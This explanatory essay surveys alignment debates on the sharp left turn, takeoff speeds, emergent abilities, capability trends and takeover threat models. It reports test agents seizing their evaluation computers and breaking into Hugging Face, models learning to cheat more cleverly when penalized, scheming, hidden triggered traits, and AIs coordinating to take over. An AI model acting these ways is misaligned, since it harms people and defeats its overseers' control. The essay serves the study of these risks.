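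Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this jump had a cause that AI development lacks. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Human culture lets people pass on what they learn as well. Pope estimates that a brain makes about two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one per generation. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes.

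Developers have no such store of wasted learning to release. To reproduce the human case, they would have to build a learner inside their system, give it about a billion times more learning than the process that shapes it, leave their goals out of its objective, and never intervene. Instead, they put most of their computing power into one large model. Although they train each new model from scratch, it uses so much more computing than its predecessor that reusing the old work would make little difference. Pope adds that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing.

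He makes a similar objection to the claim that human goals failed to generalize. Each brain learns from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two models trained on different data than one model moved to a new environment after training. Their differences don't show how one trained model would behave when its inputs change.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Pope went too far in ruling out evolution even as an illustration. He argued that if we could never cite a past case once we knew its mechanism and found that it did not directly apply to AI, we would have to reject almost every argument from history. Mowshowitz is right about illustration, but Pope is still right on his main point, that a jump caused by removing a bottleneck is weak evidence about a process without that bottleneck. The argument from feedback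 is also unaffected, because it would hold even if humans had never evolved.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI might speed up AI research, or seek out new training data that improve its abilities. He expects neither to be as abrupt as the rise of culture, and thinks people could experiment with both in advance. To argue that alignment usually survives capability advances, he lists eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances, such as better scaling rules and more efficient ways to train across many processors. He expects none of the 88 pairs to conflict disastrously, though he thinks researchers should check. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, which may need rebuilding for each new design.

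He considers AI that refines its own training data riskier, because values come mostly from data and repeated refinement could move a system's values away from human ones. This concession matters because Byrnes is concerned about models that keep learning by themselves. None of the eleven advances allowed that, and most of them only made training cheaper or models better.

### Autonomous learning

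Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope's account of culture covers only one of the three things that progress needs. These are generation, which produces and passes on new ideas; selection, which keeps the good ones; and open-ended accumulation, which builds further ideas on those. Pope points out that people pass far more ideas to each other than other animals do, and that language models already do this too, but Byrnes counts this as only generation.

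Byrnes asks us to imagine locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, though nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without new data, but it had a perfect judge because the rules of chess determine who has won. In formal mathematics, software called a proof assistant can check proofs. Mathematicians built most of their subject without one, relying on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which improves with practice. No perfect judge exists for military strategy, running a business or moral philosophy, so an AI would need discernment to make progress in them by itself.

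Pope expects an AI's progress in a new field to depend on how much new data it can gather there. Byrnes objects that some scientists have learned far more than others from the same amount of measurement, and that many discoveries could be made from published papers that nobody has analysed well. He accepts that experiments matter and that fields without clear tests tend to go wrong, but argues that a researcher without judgement doesn't know which experiment to run or what to conclude from it.

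In January 2025 Byrnes thought that AI models lacked the full combination. They could often judge an idea well, but they couldn't use that judgement to revise their permanent knowledge, as a person does after finding a mistake. Lessons lasted only one session unless developers retrained the model. He warned that this might change soon, and AI has advanced a great deal since. For Byrnes, the left turn is the transition to AI capable of open-ended, autonomous learning in any domain, so a larger model getting a better score doesn't count as a small left turn.

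A commenter on Byrnes's review argued that progress would be smooth because extra computing power brings slow returns. The commenter cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing needed for training rises as the twentieth power of the desired accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing. Byrnes replied that he was describing a different kind of improvement. Over the past 100,000 years, people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and without anyone giving them better training.

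### The story of Ev

To repair the evolution analogy, Byrnes replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn and drives such as hunger, a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa at that time, adjusts it until people behave as she hoped, then leaves and returns in 2025.

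| Human history | The usual analogy | Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, or Ev | The training algorithm | The programmers |
| Innate drives | Goals that training leaves in the AI | Drives that the programmers design |
| Learning in one lifetime | What the AI does after training | Training |
| The last 100,000 years | The AI after its left turn | AIs working things out without detailed human approval |

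Ev finds people taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, exploring video games instead of the landscape, and caring about the position of Jupiter. She never made them want genetic fitness itself. This hardly mattered in her test environment, but it mattered more as they changed their surroundings, because each invention gave them options her tests had not covered. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the learner creates the situations its training did not prepare it for. He thinks another 100,000 years would surprise Ev even more, so the effect doesn't depend on the one-time arrival of culture.

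Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, two critics of the usual analogy, have argued that Ev should be fairly pleased, because people have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants might settle the galaxy. Byrnes replies that the story doesn't specify what Ev ultimately wanted. If people replaced their DNA with something more resistant to cancer, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she had cared about DNA itself. His argument requires only that she be surprised, because programmers surprised by a powerful AI may not like what they find.

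This version avoids Pope's objection that ancient and modern people are separate training runs, because each person's lifetime now corresponds to a training run and the programmers correspond to Ev. A commenter on Mowshowitz's response rejects this version as well, because programmers choose their methods for reasons unlike the causes at work in evolution. That is a fair objection to using the story to predict how often programmers will fail, but a weaker one to the claim that designers struggle to predict the behaviour of learners who keep creating new situations. Ev also lacked the tools that programmers have, such as close supervision and ways to look inside the system. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important, and he thinks supervising an AI while it runs would help more than testing it beforehand.

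### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge (2024) argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He had noticed a remark in a machine-learning paper that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use it to teach that model what people prefer. If scoring is easier than acting, an AI's grasp of what people want should extend beyond its ability to bring it about.

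He gives several reasons. Reward models work well even when they are small additions to a much larger model, and language models already judge ethical situations about as well as people do. Theoretical results in computer science suggest that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it, and adults criticize results far more easily than they produce them. Human values are also relatively easy to learn because people discuss them constantly in the texts that models train on. Finally, a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad. This caution does little harm when the aim is safety, but an agent trying to accomplish something difficult has to explore.

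*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (NeurIPS 2024) gives some support to the point about judging. It reports that a model trained to evaluate solutions, with human supervision only on easier mathematics problems (such as levels 1 to 3 of a standard set), could effectively score candidate solutions to harder ones (such as levels 4 and 5). This shows that a judge can be useful beyond the level of its human supervision. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a solution is right or wrong whatever anyone prefers.

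Being able to judge an outcome is also different from caring about it. Soares anticipated evidence of this kind in 2022, when he wrote that he expected AI to get better at answering moral questions but did not think this would tell us much about alignment. He argued that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to think chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be more willing to give up their hunger drive for genetic fitness.

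Millidge writes that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the kind of agent he describes. He also warns that a powerful model optimizing directly against a weaker reward model could find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. So his thesis does more to show that future AI will understand human values than that it will act on them.

### Supervision and autonomy

Byrnes thinks the two theses are partly about different situations. A person who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. Similarly, if an AI really is motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motivation can guide it in many situations that its training didn't include. The dispute is over whether the motivation would survive if the AI kept discovering new ideas and options by itself.

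If people take part in nearly every step, they can give feedback on each discovery. Most people used language models this way when Byrnes wrote, and he was happy with that, but he doubts it will last. In his view, researchers who hope for a tenfold speed-up from AI assistants are already assuming AI that works without people in the loop.

Another hope is that an autonomous AI would apply its creativity only to its task, such as designing a protein, and not to satisfying its own drives. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless. He thinks the outcome depends on how the AI came to learn autonomously, which nobody yet knew.

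Programmers might also succeed where Ev failed by making the AI explicitly want the right thing. One commenter on the review argued that genes can hold only a little information, so they have to tie human drives to simple signals such as sweetness, which are easy to satisfy in ways that defeat their purpose. A language model, by contrast, has learned concepts from books, court judgments and millions of personal stories, so its goals could refer to concepts, which apply more widely than sensations. This is a good reason to expect programmers to do better than Ev. Byrnes grants that such plans are not certain to fail, but he leans towards pessimism because a fixed goal would have to keep its meaning through many rounds of new ideas.

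He suggests that programmers could instead give an AI social and moral drives somewhat like our own and then accept whatever it comes to want on reflection, much as each human generation does with the next. An AI that turned out well under this plan would not have kept its makers' goals, so its development would be a left turn that did not end in disaster.

Carlsmith gives a different reason for optimism in the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Even if good behaviour in today's AI comes from a mix of strange, inhuman drives, a similar mix might produce equally good behaviour in more powerful systems. Image classifiers do not see as people do, and they can misread pictures with small changes that would fool nobody, but they may still be reliable enough for their purpose. The comparison works best for systems whose new inputs resemble the old ones, and using it for an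 AI that creates its own new situations means assuming part of what the two sides dispute.

### What would count as evidence

People who expect a left turn and people who doubt it make similar predictions about AI before that point, so the good behaviour of current models is only weak evidence against one. Suppose someone gives the left turn a 50% chance, and thinks current models would behave well with 80% probability if it is coming and 95% if it is not. Seeing them behave well multiplies the odds of a left turn by 0.80/0.95, which lowers its probability only to about 46%.

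Soares acknowledged that most of the early evidence he expected was already in, so people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He wrote that he might change his mind if the technical understanding of intelligence improved, or if AI passed some threshold of capability without a left turn. He could not specify the threshold and only hoped he would recognize it. Without a stated threshold, the forecast is hard to refute, which counts against it even if the reasoning behind it is good.

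Pope proposed a more definite test, in which researchers would pick an alignment technique and a capability advance at random, apply both to a model, and measure whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Frequent and severe failures would count against his view. Successes would support it for the kinds of advances he listed, but Byrnes could accept all of them, because he expects the left turn to come from a kind of learning that those advances don't include.

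An experiment based on Byrnes's version would be a stronger test of both sides' claims. Researchers could let a model learn by itself for a long time, keep what it learns, and work in a domain where nothing automatically judges its work. If its skills grew while its honesty and willingness to accept shutdown decayed, this would be good evidence for a left turn. If both habits held through several rounds of learning, even after the model had found options its trainers never considered, this would be good evidence for Millidge and Pope. The result would be less informative if the model knew it was in an experiment.

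Developers can already test whether unwanted traits pass from one model to another. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarized in 2026, the researcher Owain Evans discussed training cheaper models on the output of others. If the original model has bad traits, the new one may pick them up even after developers remove the visibly bad outputs, because the traits can survive in subtler patterns and stay hidden until something triggers them. This supports the pessimists' view that developers may not know which values they are instilling. But Evans's work also shows that traits such as sycophancy have internal representations that researchers can monitor and adjust, so they might be able to watch a trait change during training.

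Optimists could also try to widen what alignment training covers. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including decisions such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the chance arises. If this made systems behave well in unrelated new situations, the gap between skills and values would start to look like an ordinary shortage of data. But the training could backfire if a highly intelligent system came to see it as a lie.

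Neither side had given up its position by 2026. In February, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes still expected superintelligent AI to be callous unless someone invents new techniques, and he did not accept the good behaviour of people and language models as evidence against this. The Goodfire essay also treats the problem as unsolved and predicts that it will get worse as developers rely more on long, open-ended training tasks. Both forecasts would be less credible if such training kept producing more creative and independent systems whose values stayed close to what their makers intended, even in situations the makers had not foreseen.

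## Gradual progress: what it means and what the record shows

Researchers who doubt that a sharp left turn will happen often expect AI to improve gradually instead. That word has at least three meanings. Progress is smooth if scores on tests of ability rise without jumps. It is slow if the change takes many years. It is continuous in kind if each new system works and learns in much the same way as the one before it. Any of these can be true while the other two are false, as three invented histories of a takeoff illustrate:

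| Invented history | Smooth | Slow | Continuous in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| For three months, a company switches to a new design every week, and each design scores slightly higher than the last | Yes | No | No |
| Scores leap twice, fifteen years apart, each time because someone invents an unrelated design | No | Yes | No |
| In one month, a company trains its existing design with a hundred times more computing power, and its scores leap | No | No | Yes |

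People often confuse smooth progress with slow progress because they use "slow takeoff" for both. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy models a takeoff that is smooth but fast, driven by effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though its height changes continuously.

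Continuity in kind matters most for the left turn. Byrnes expects the danger to come from AI that learns by itself in any domain, which would be a new kind of system even if its first test scores were ordinary.

### The argument over takeoff speeds

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI first. That earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. Investors would also have a strong reason to fund it. If somebody could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely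 transformed the economy, and collected the profits.

Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so people would see the takeoff coming. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

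Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to gradual progress, and Soares also relies on it. Christiano replied that natural selection was not optimizing apes for usefulness. A trait that nobody is optimizing can change abruptly, but AI developers will be working hard on usefulness, so he expects it to increase steadily.

Yudkowsky disputed the essay in 2021, first in a running commentary and then in a long written conversation with Christiano. He accepted that nearly every invention has a precursor but denied that the precursor has nearly the same effect. He argued that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slightly slower than their first successful aeroplane, and that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment humans have but have not got even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

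Yudkowsky also used the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. The multiplication factor is the size of each generation divided by the size of the one before, and the reaction grows only if the factor is above 1. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. He thinks AI that improves AI could behave like this, so that a system slightly below the threshold would give little warning of what a system slightly above it would do.

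Christiano replied that AI will speed up research before it can do research alone. At some point AI will double the speed of the whole field, and the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If a system could improve itself to an extreme level in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have started the takeoff. He granted that a single project can leap ahead, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did, but he attributed that leap to a large company entering a field previously led by individual programmers. Such a leap is harder in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars on research. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if AI research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

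The two also disagreed about the economy. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back the economic effects of even very good AI. A computer might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but the approval process would take just as long. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules.

Because of this, Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet that would separate their views before it was too late to collect. Both can explain why world output has not come close to growing by 19% a year. Yudkowsky expects no such growth before the end, and Christiano can say that the AI that will cause it has not arrived. Christiano's forecast would fail if an overwhelmingly powerful AI appeared while the economy was still growing at its usual rate. AI capabilities are easier to check in advance, and researchers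 have argued about jumps in them since at least 2022.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The debate over jumps moved to language models in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

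Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each token is correct with probability p, that errors are independent, and that the answer has L tokens. An exact-match test, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, then has an expected score of p^L. A test that counts wrong tokens has an expected score of about L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two tests give very different pictures of the same improvement:

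| Chance that each token is correct | Chance that the whole answer is correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, so it appears to lack the ability entirely.

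Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring exact matches, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they kept the exact-match score but generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

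They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests where other researchers had marked the emergent abilities by hand. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model rates the right option most likely and no credit otherwise. For tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under the multiple-choice grade, they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable metric.

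Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a metric can improve smoothly because it measures the wrong thing. A Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. Suppose one model always puts 100% on the first of four options, and another always puts 25% on each. Both are guessing, but if the right answers are evenly spread, the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better.

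They also proposed a different definition of emergence, based on pre-training loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. An ability is emergent under this definition if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that some abilities appear once the loss falls to a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous metrics. The review also reports that Lu and colleagues attribute the apparent emergence to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

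*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but improves steadily on a finer one. Many dangerous tasks are closer to pass-or-fail, since a break-in that requires ten correct steps fails if one is wrong, so the pass-or-fail score better shows when the danger arrives. The finer score is more useful for judging when people could have foreseen the danger, but only if they thought to measure the individual steps.

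Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump on a chart need not reflect a sudden change inside the model, but they did not show that sudden changes never happen. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Where the measurements stand

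The broadest long-running measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI introduced in October 2025. It combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, and covers only models with scores on at least four of them. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

By this measure, progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to two types of record-setting model. The line for models without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rose 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose 14 points a year.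 When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line began almost 5 points above the older one, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate.

This was a small jump that came with a change in how developers build AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models do more computing per question, and had them write out their reasoning. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of ability, then tested how well each predicted the scores of the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises without limit as a fixed date approaches. A separate line for each type of model worked best on three of the four measures. However, several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so we cannot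 tell from the record so far whether progress will continue at a steady rate or keep accelerating.

The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Each task gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch warns that the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Skills that are harder to check may have improved more slowly. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

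The line for reasoning models has since passed a modest test. Epoch fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and no model beat the June record for almost three months. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167, more than four points above that record. This was still close to the trend, since the line predicted about 165 for that date, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. The line predicts about 169 for early December 2026. Christiano expected steps like this in 2021, when he said that their size would depend on when companies decided to release their models.

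METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to practical work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months later. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. This growth looks smooth on a logarithmic scale, but it multiplies the horizon by 17 in a year. Another year at that rate would raise the horizon from just over five hours to about ninety, or more than two working weeks.

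We can no longer tell whether that happened. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. Without enough of them, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. If the line on METR's chart went flat or rose steeply, that would therefore be weak evidence that progress had stopped or jumped.

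ARC-AGI-3 had the opposite problem: it was almost too hard for AI when it came out. People can solve all of its interactive environments, but *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper released in March 2026 and revised in April, reports a best score of 0.5% among leading models. The foundation later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the environments to a model and passes back its moves, and is the one to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, which is a newer version of the difficulty that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

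### Why an average can be smooth when a skill is not

Between March and September 2026, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose more than a hundredfold, while the best ECI score rose by about 8 points, close to its usual pace. Both can be right because the ECI averages over many skills, which do not all improve at the same time.

Suppose there are a hundred skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. If models acquire one every month, the average score across all hundred rises in a straight line, by one percentage point a month, even though each skill appears all at once. That trend would predict next month's average almost exactly, but not which skill comes next. The chart would look the same whether the next skill was translating poetry or breaking into secure computers.

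Epoch's mathematics index makes this more precise. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is the logistic curve again, with ability in the place of useful work. Suppose a question has a = 4 and b = 2, and ability rises steadily by two units a year. The chance of a correct answer is 2% when θ is 1, 50% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 3, so nearly all the improvement takes place within a single year. A test made up of such questions looks impossible for a long time, then improves very quickly, and then is too easy to be useful. An index that combines tests of many difficulties can keep rising steadily because some test is always in its steep part.

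On such a scale, equal gains in ability mean equal gains in the log odds of answering a given question, but not necessarily in usefulness or danger. An index could rise by 14 points a year while the number of tasks people can safely leave to AI, or the damage it could do, stayed almost constant for years and then increased sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues quote earlier researchers who had similarly observed that the general performance of language models is predictable even though a particular ability can appear abruptly.

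### What smooth curves cannot settle

These indices measure skill, so they can't show whether alignment carries over to stronger systems. That depends more on whether the stronger systems are the same kind of system as the weaker ones than on whether scores rise smoothly. Reasoning models show that the two are only loosely connected. Their training methods were new and could in principle have altered their goals, but on the index the change appeared as a few extra points and a steeper line.

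A smooth curve also doesn't show whether people have time to react. In the 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that a continuous process can still move too fast for people to correct their mistakes. His example is the German invasion of France in 1940. The German army crossed the Ardennes one battalion after another, so the French could in theory have learned from the first battalion before the next one came. They had expected the crossing to take at least three days and probably a week, which would have given them time to bring up their own troops. The Germans were faster, and nobody could redesign the Maginot Line fortifications in the meantime.

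His other example is the Mars Observer, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes during eleven months of flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. The leak was gradual, but nobody on Earth could see it, so the extra months did not help.

The point can be put as a comparison between two periods. Let c₁ be the level of capability at which a problem with AI motives first becomes visible, c₂ the level at which people can no longer correct it, and r the rate at which capability rises. People then have

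W = (c₂ − c₁)/r

years to notice the problem, understand it and repair it. Suppose the two levels are 10 ECI points apart and a repair takes a year. At the older rate of 6 points a year, W is 20 months and the repair is finished in time. At the present rate of 14 points a year, W is less than 9 months and it is not. Both lines are equally straight. And if the problem is like the leak in the Mars Observer, which became visible only when it caused the explosion, c₁ equals c₂ and W is zero at any speed.

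This comparison also allows for Christiano's view. If weaker systems show the same problems as stronger ones, c₁ will be low, and AI that speeds up research could shorten the repair as well as raise r. Unlike France, developers can also stop training a system when they see a warning sign, which lowers r to zero until they resume. This works only if they recognize it as a warning and every other developer close to c₂ stops too.

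## The first critical try

The third item in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) is that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He means the first time an AI operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, when a badly aligned system would kill everyone and leave no chance to try again.

Several kinds of system would count. One is an AI that can design molecular-scale machines and has its makers' permission to build them. Another lacks that permission but can get onto the internet and pay a person to combine the ingredients. A third understands people well enough to operate them like machinery, and needs only two-way communication with a human. In the last two examples, the critical try could begin without anyone deciding to start it.

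Yudkowsky wrote that we can gather all sorts of information from weaker AI systems that will not kill us if we make a mistake with them. But nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, and he attributes most of the danger to this. If humanity could go back four years each time an AI destroyed it, he thinks we would find out which ideas work within a century, or about 25 attempts.

The forum post *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* discusses this item alongside the tenth on the list, which is that developers do alignment training in safe conditions but need the results to hold in dangerous ones. The writer asks whether the safe attempts provide enough data. Either problem can occur without the other. A parachutist whose parachute fails gets no second jump, but the manufacturer has tested thousands like it. A cook using an unfamiliar oven can't rely on past results,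 but a burnt cake does little harm. Yudkowsky thinks AI has both problems.

### When a critical try is dangerous

Carlsmith pointed out in June 2024 that critical tries are common and mostly harmless. The first sip from a bottle of water is one, because if the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. In general, an action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it relies on that assumption and would end in disaster if the assumption were false. So anyone who argues that a critical try is dangerous also has to show that failure is reasonably likely.

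He also noted that people can still learn from nonfatal failures. For example, developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover and study what it did. Something close to this happened in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano argued in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and that the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

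People can study a non-fatal failure, but they may not learn the right lesson from it. Christiano warns that when developers penalize models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Such a failure is useful only if developers can tell whether a repair fixed the problem or hid it.

People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as Carlsmith illustrates with the Moon landing. Engineers usually manage this by practicing in conditions where mistakes do less harm, but which are similar enough to the real attempt to make them confident beforehand. He thinks the core of the worry about AI is that this kind of rehearsal will not work. This is separate from the claim that there is only one try, and people could accept either claim without the other.

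He also points out that the phrase "get it right" suggests survival depends on skill, when it may depend partly on facts nobody has discovered yet. Suppose developers are unsure whether an AI is scheming, meaning that it pretends to be aligned so it can gain power later. If their training method doesn't produce schemers, the system was safe all along and they didn't need a way to remove scheming, but going ahead without knowing this would still be reckless. In such a case, research is valuable because it shows whether it is safe to go ahead, even if it adds nothing to the design.

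### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which AI could disempower humanity if it tried. Before any AI has that advantage, an attempt would fail, so people are safe from takeover whatever the AI wants, but afterwards they are safe only if the AI chooses not to try.

This change may not happen at a definite moment. One system might have a 1% chance of succeeding at a takeover, its successor 10%, and the next one 60%, and developers might not know which they had built. In an interview that Mowshowitz discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said current methods of assessing risk are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

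Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AI agents a takeover would need and whether they would have to work together. He counts copies of a system as one agent if they have a common origin and the same goals for the world. He counts systems from different companies as separate agents even if their goals are similar.

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | What has to happen for a disaster | Carlsmith's view of preventing the advantage |
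|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent, without help from other AI agents | That agent tries | Possible, and worth working towards |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to work together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder than preventing a unilateral advantage |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power within a short period, even separately | They all do so within that period | Harder still, because cutting off communication is not enough |
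| Long-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power over a long period, even separately | They all do so over that period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

To prevent a unilateral advantage, people would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single agent. This is difficult if one AI starts far ahead or can quickly copy and improve itself, and easier if several groups have AI of similar strength and defensive technology keeps improving.

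The usual defence against one powerful AI is another powerful AI. To stop a superintelligent hacker, people might need a superintelligent system guarding their computers, and to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they can't understand, they might need a second AI that can. But this defence can make it possible for several AIs to take over together, even if none could do so alone. If only agents B, C and D can stop agent A from taking over, then all four together could probably do it.

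Carlsmith thinks this is likely, but not certain, if AI development continues unabated. Some of the defence could come from software without goals, tools that people can check themselves, or human work. The agents may also be unable to coordinate. He suggests blocking private communication between AI systems could be an important defence while they are only somewhat more capable than people, but he doubts it would work on highly superintelligent ones.

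The agents in a correlated takeover need not communicate. A war or natural disaster might raise many agents' chances of success at the same time. One agent's open grab for power could also prompt others to act, either because they expect its defeat to leave them worse off or because they want a share if it wins. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second appears, but they may not manage this if the gap is only a few days.

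Requiring more agents to take part in a takeover makes disaster less likely, but how much less depends on whether the agents' motives vary. Suppose there are five agents, each with a 10% chance of wanting to take over. If any of them could do it alone and their motives are independent, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a takeover needs all five, the chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the developers gave all five the same training with the same possible flaw, either all of them want to take over or none do. The chance is then 10% whether a takeover needs one agent or all five.

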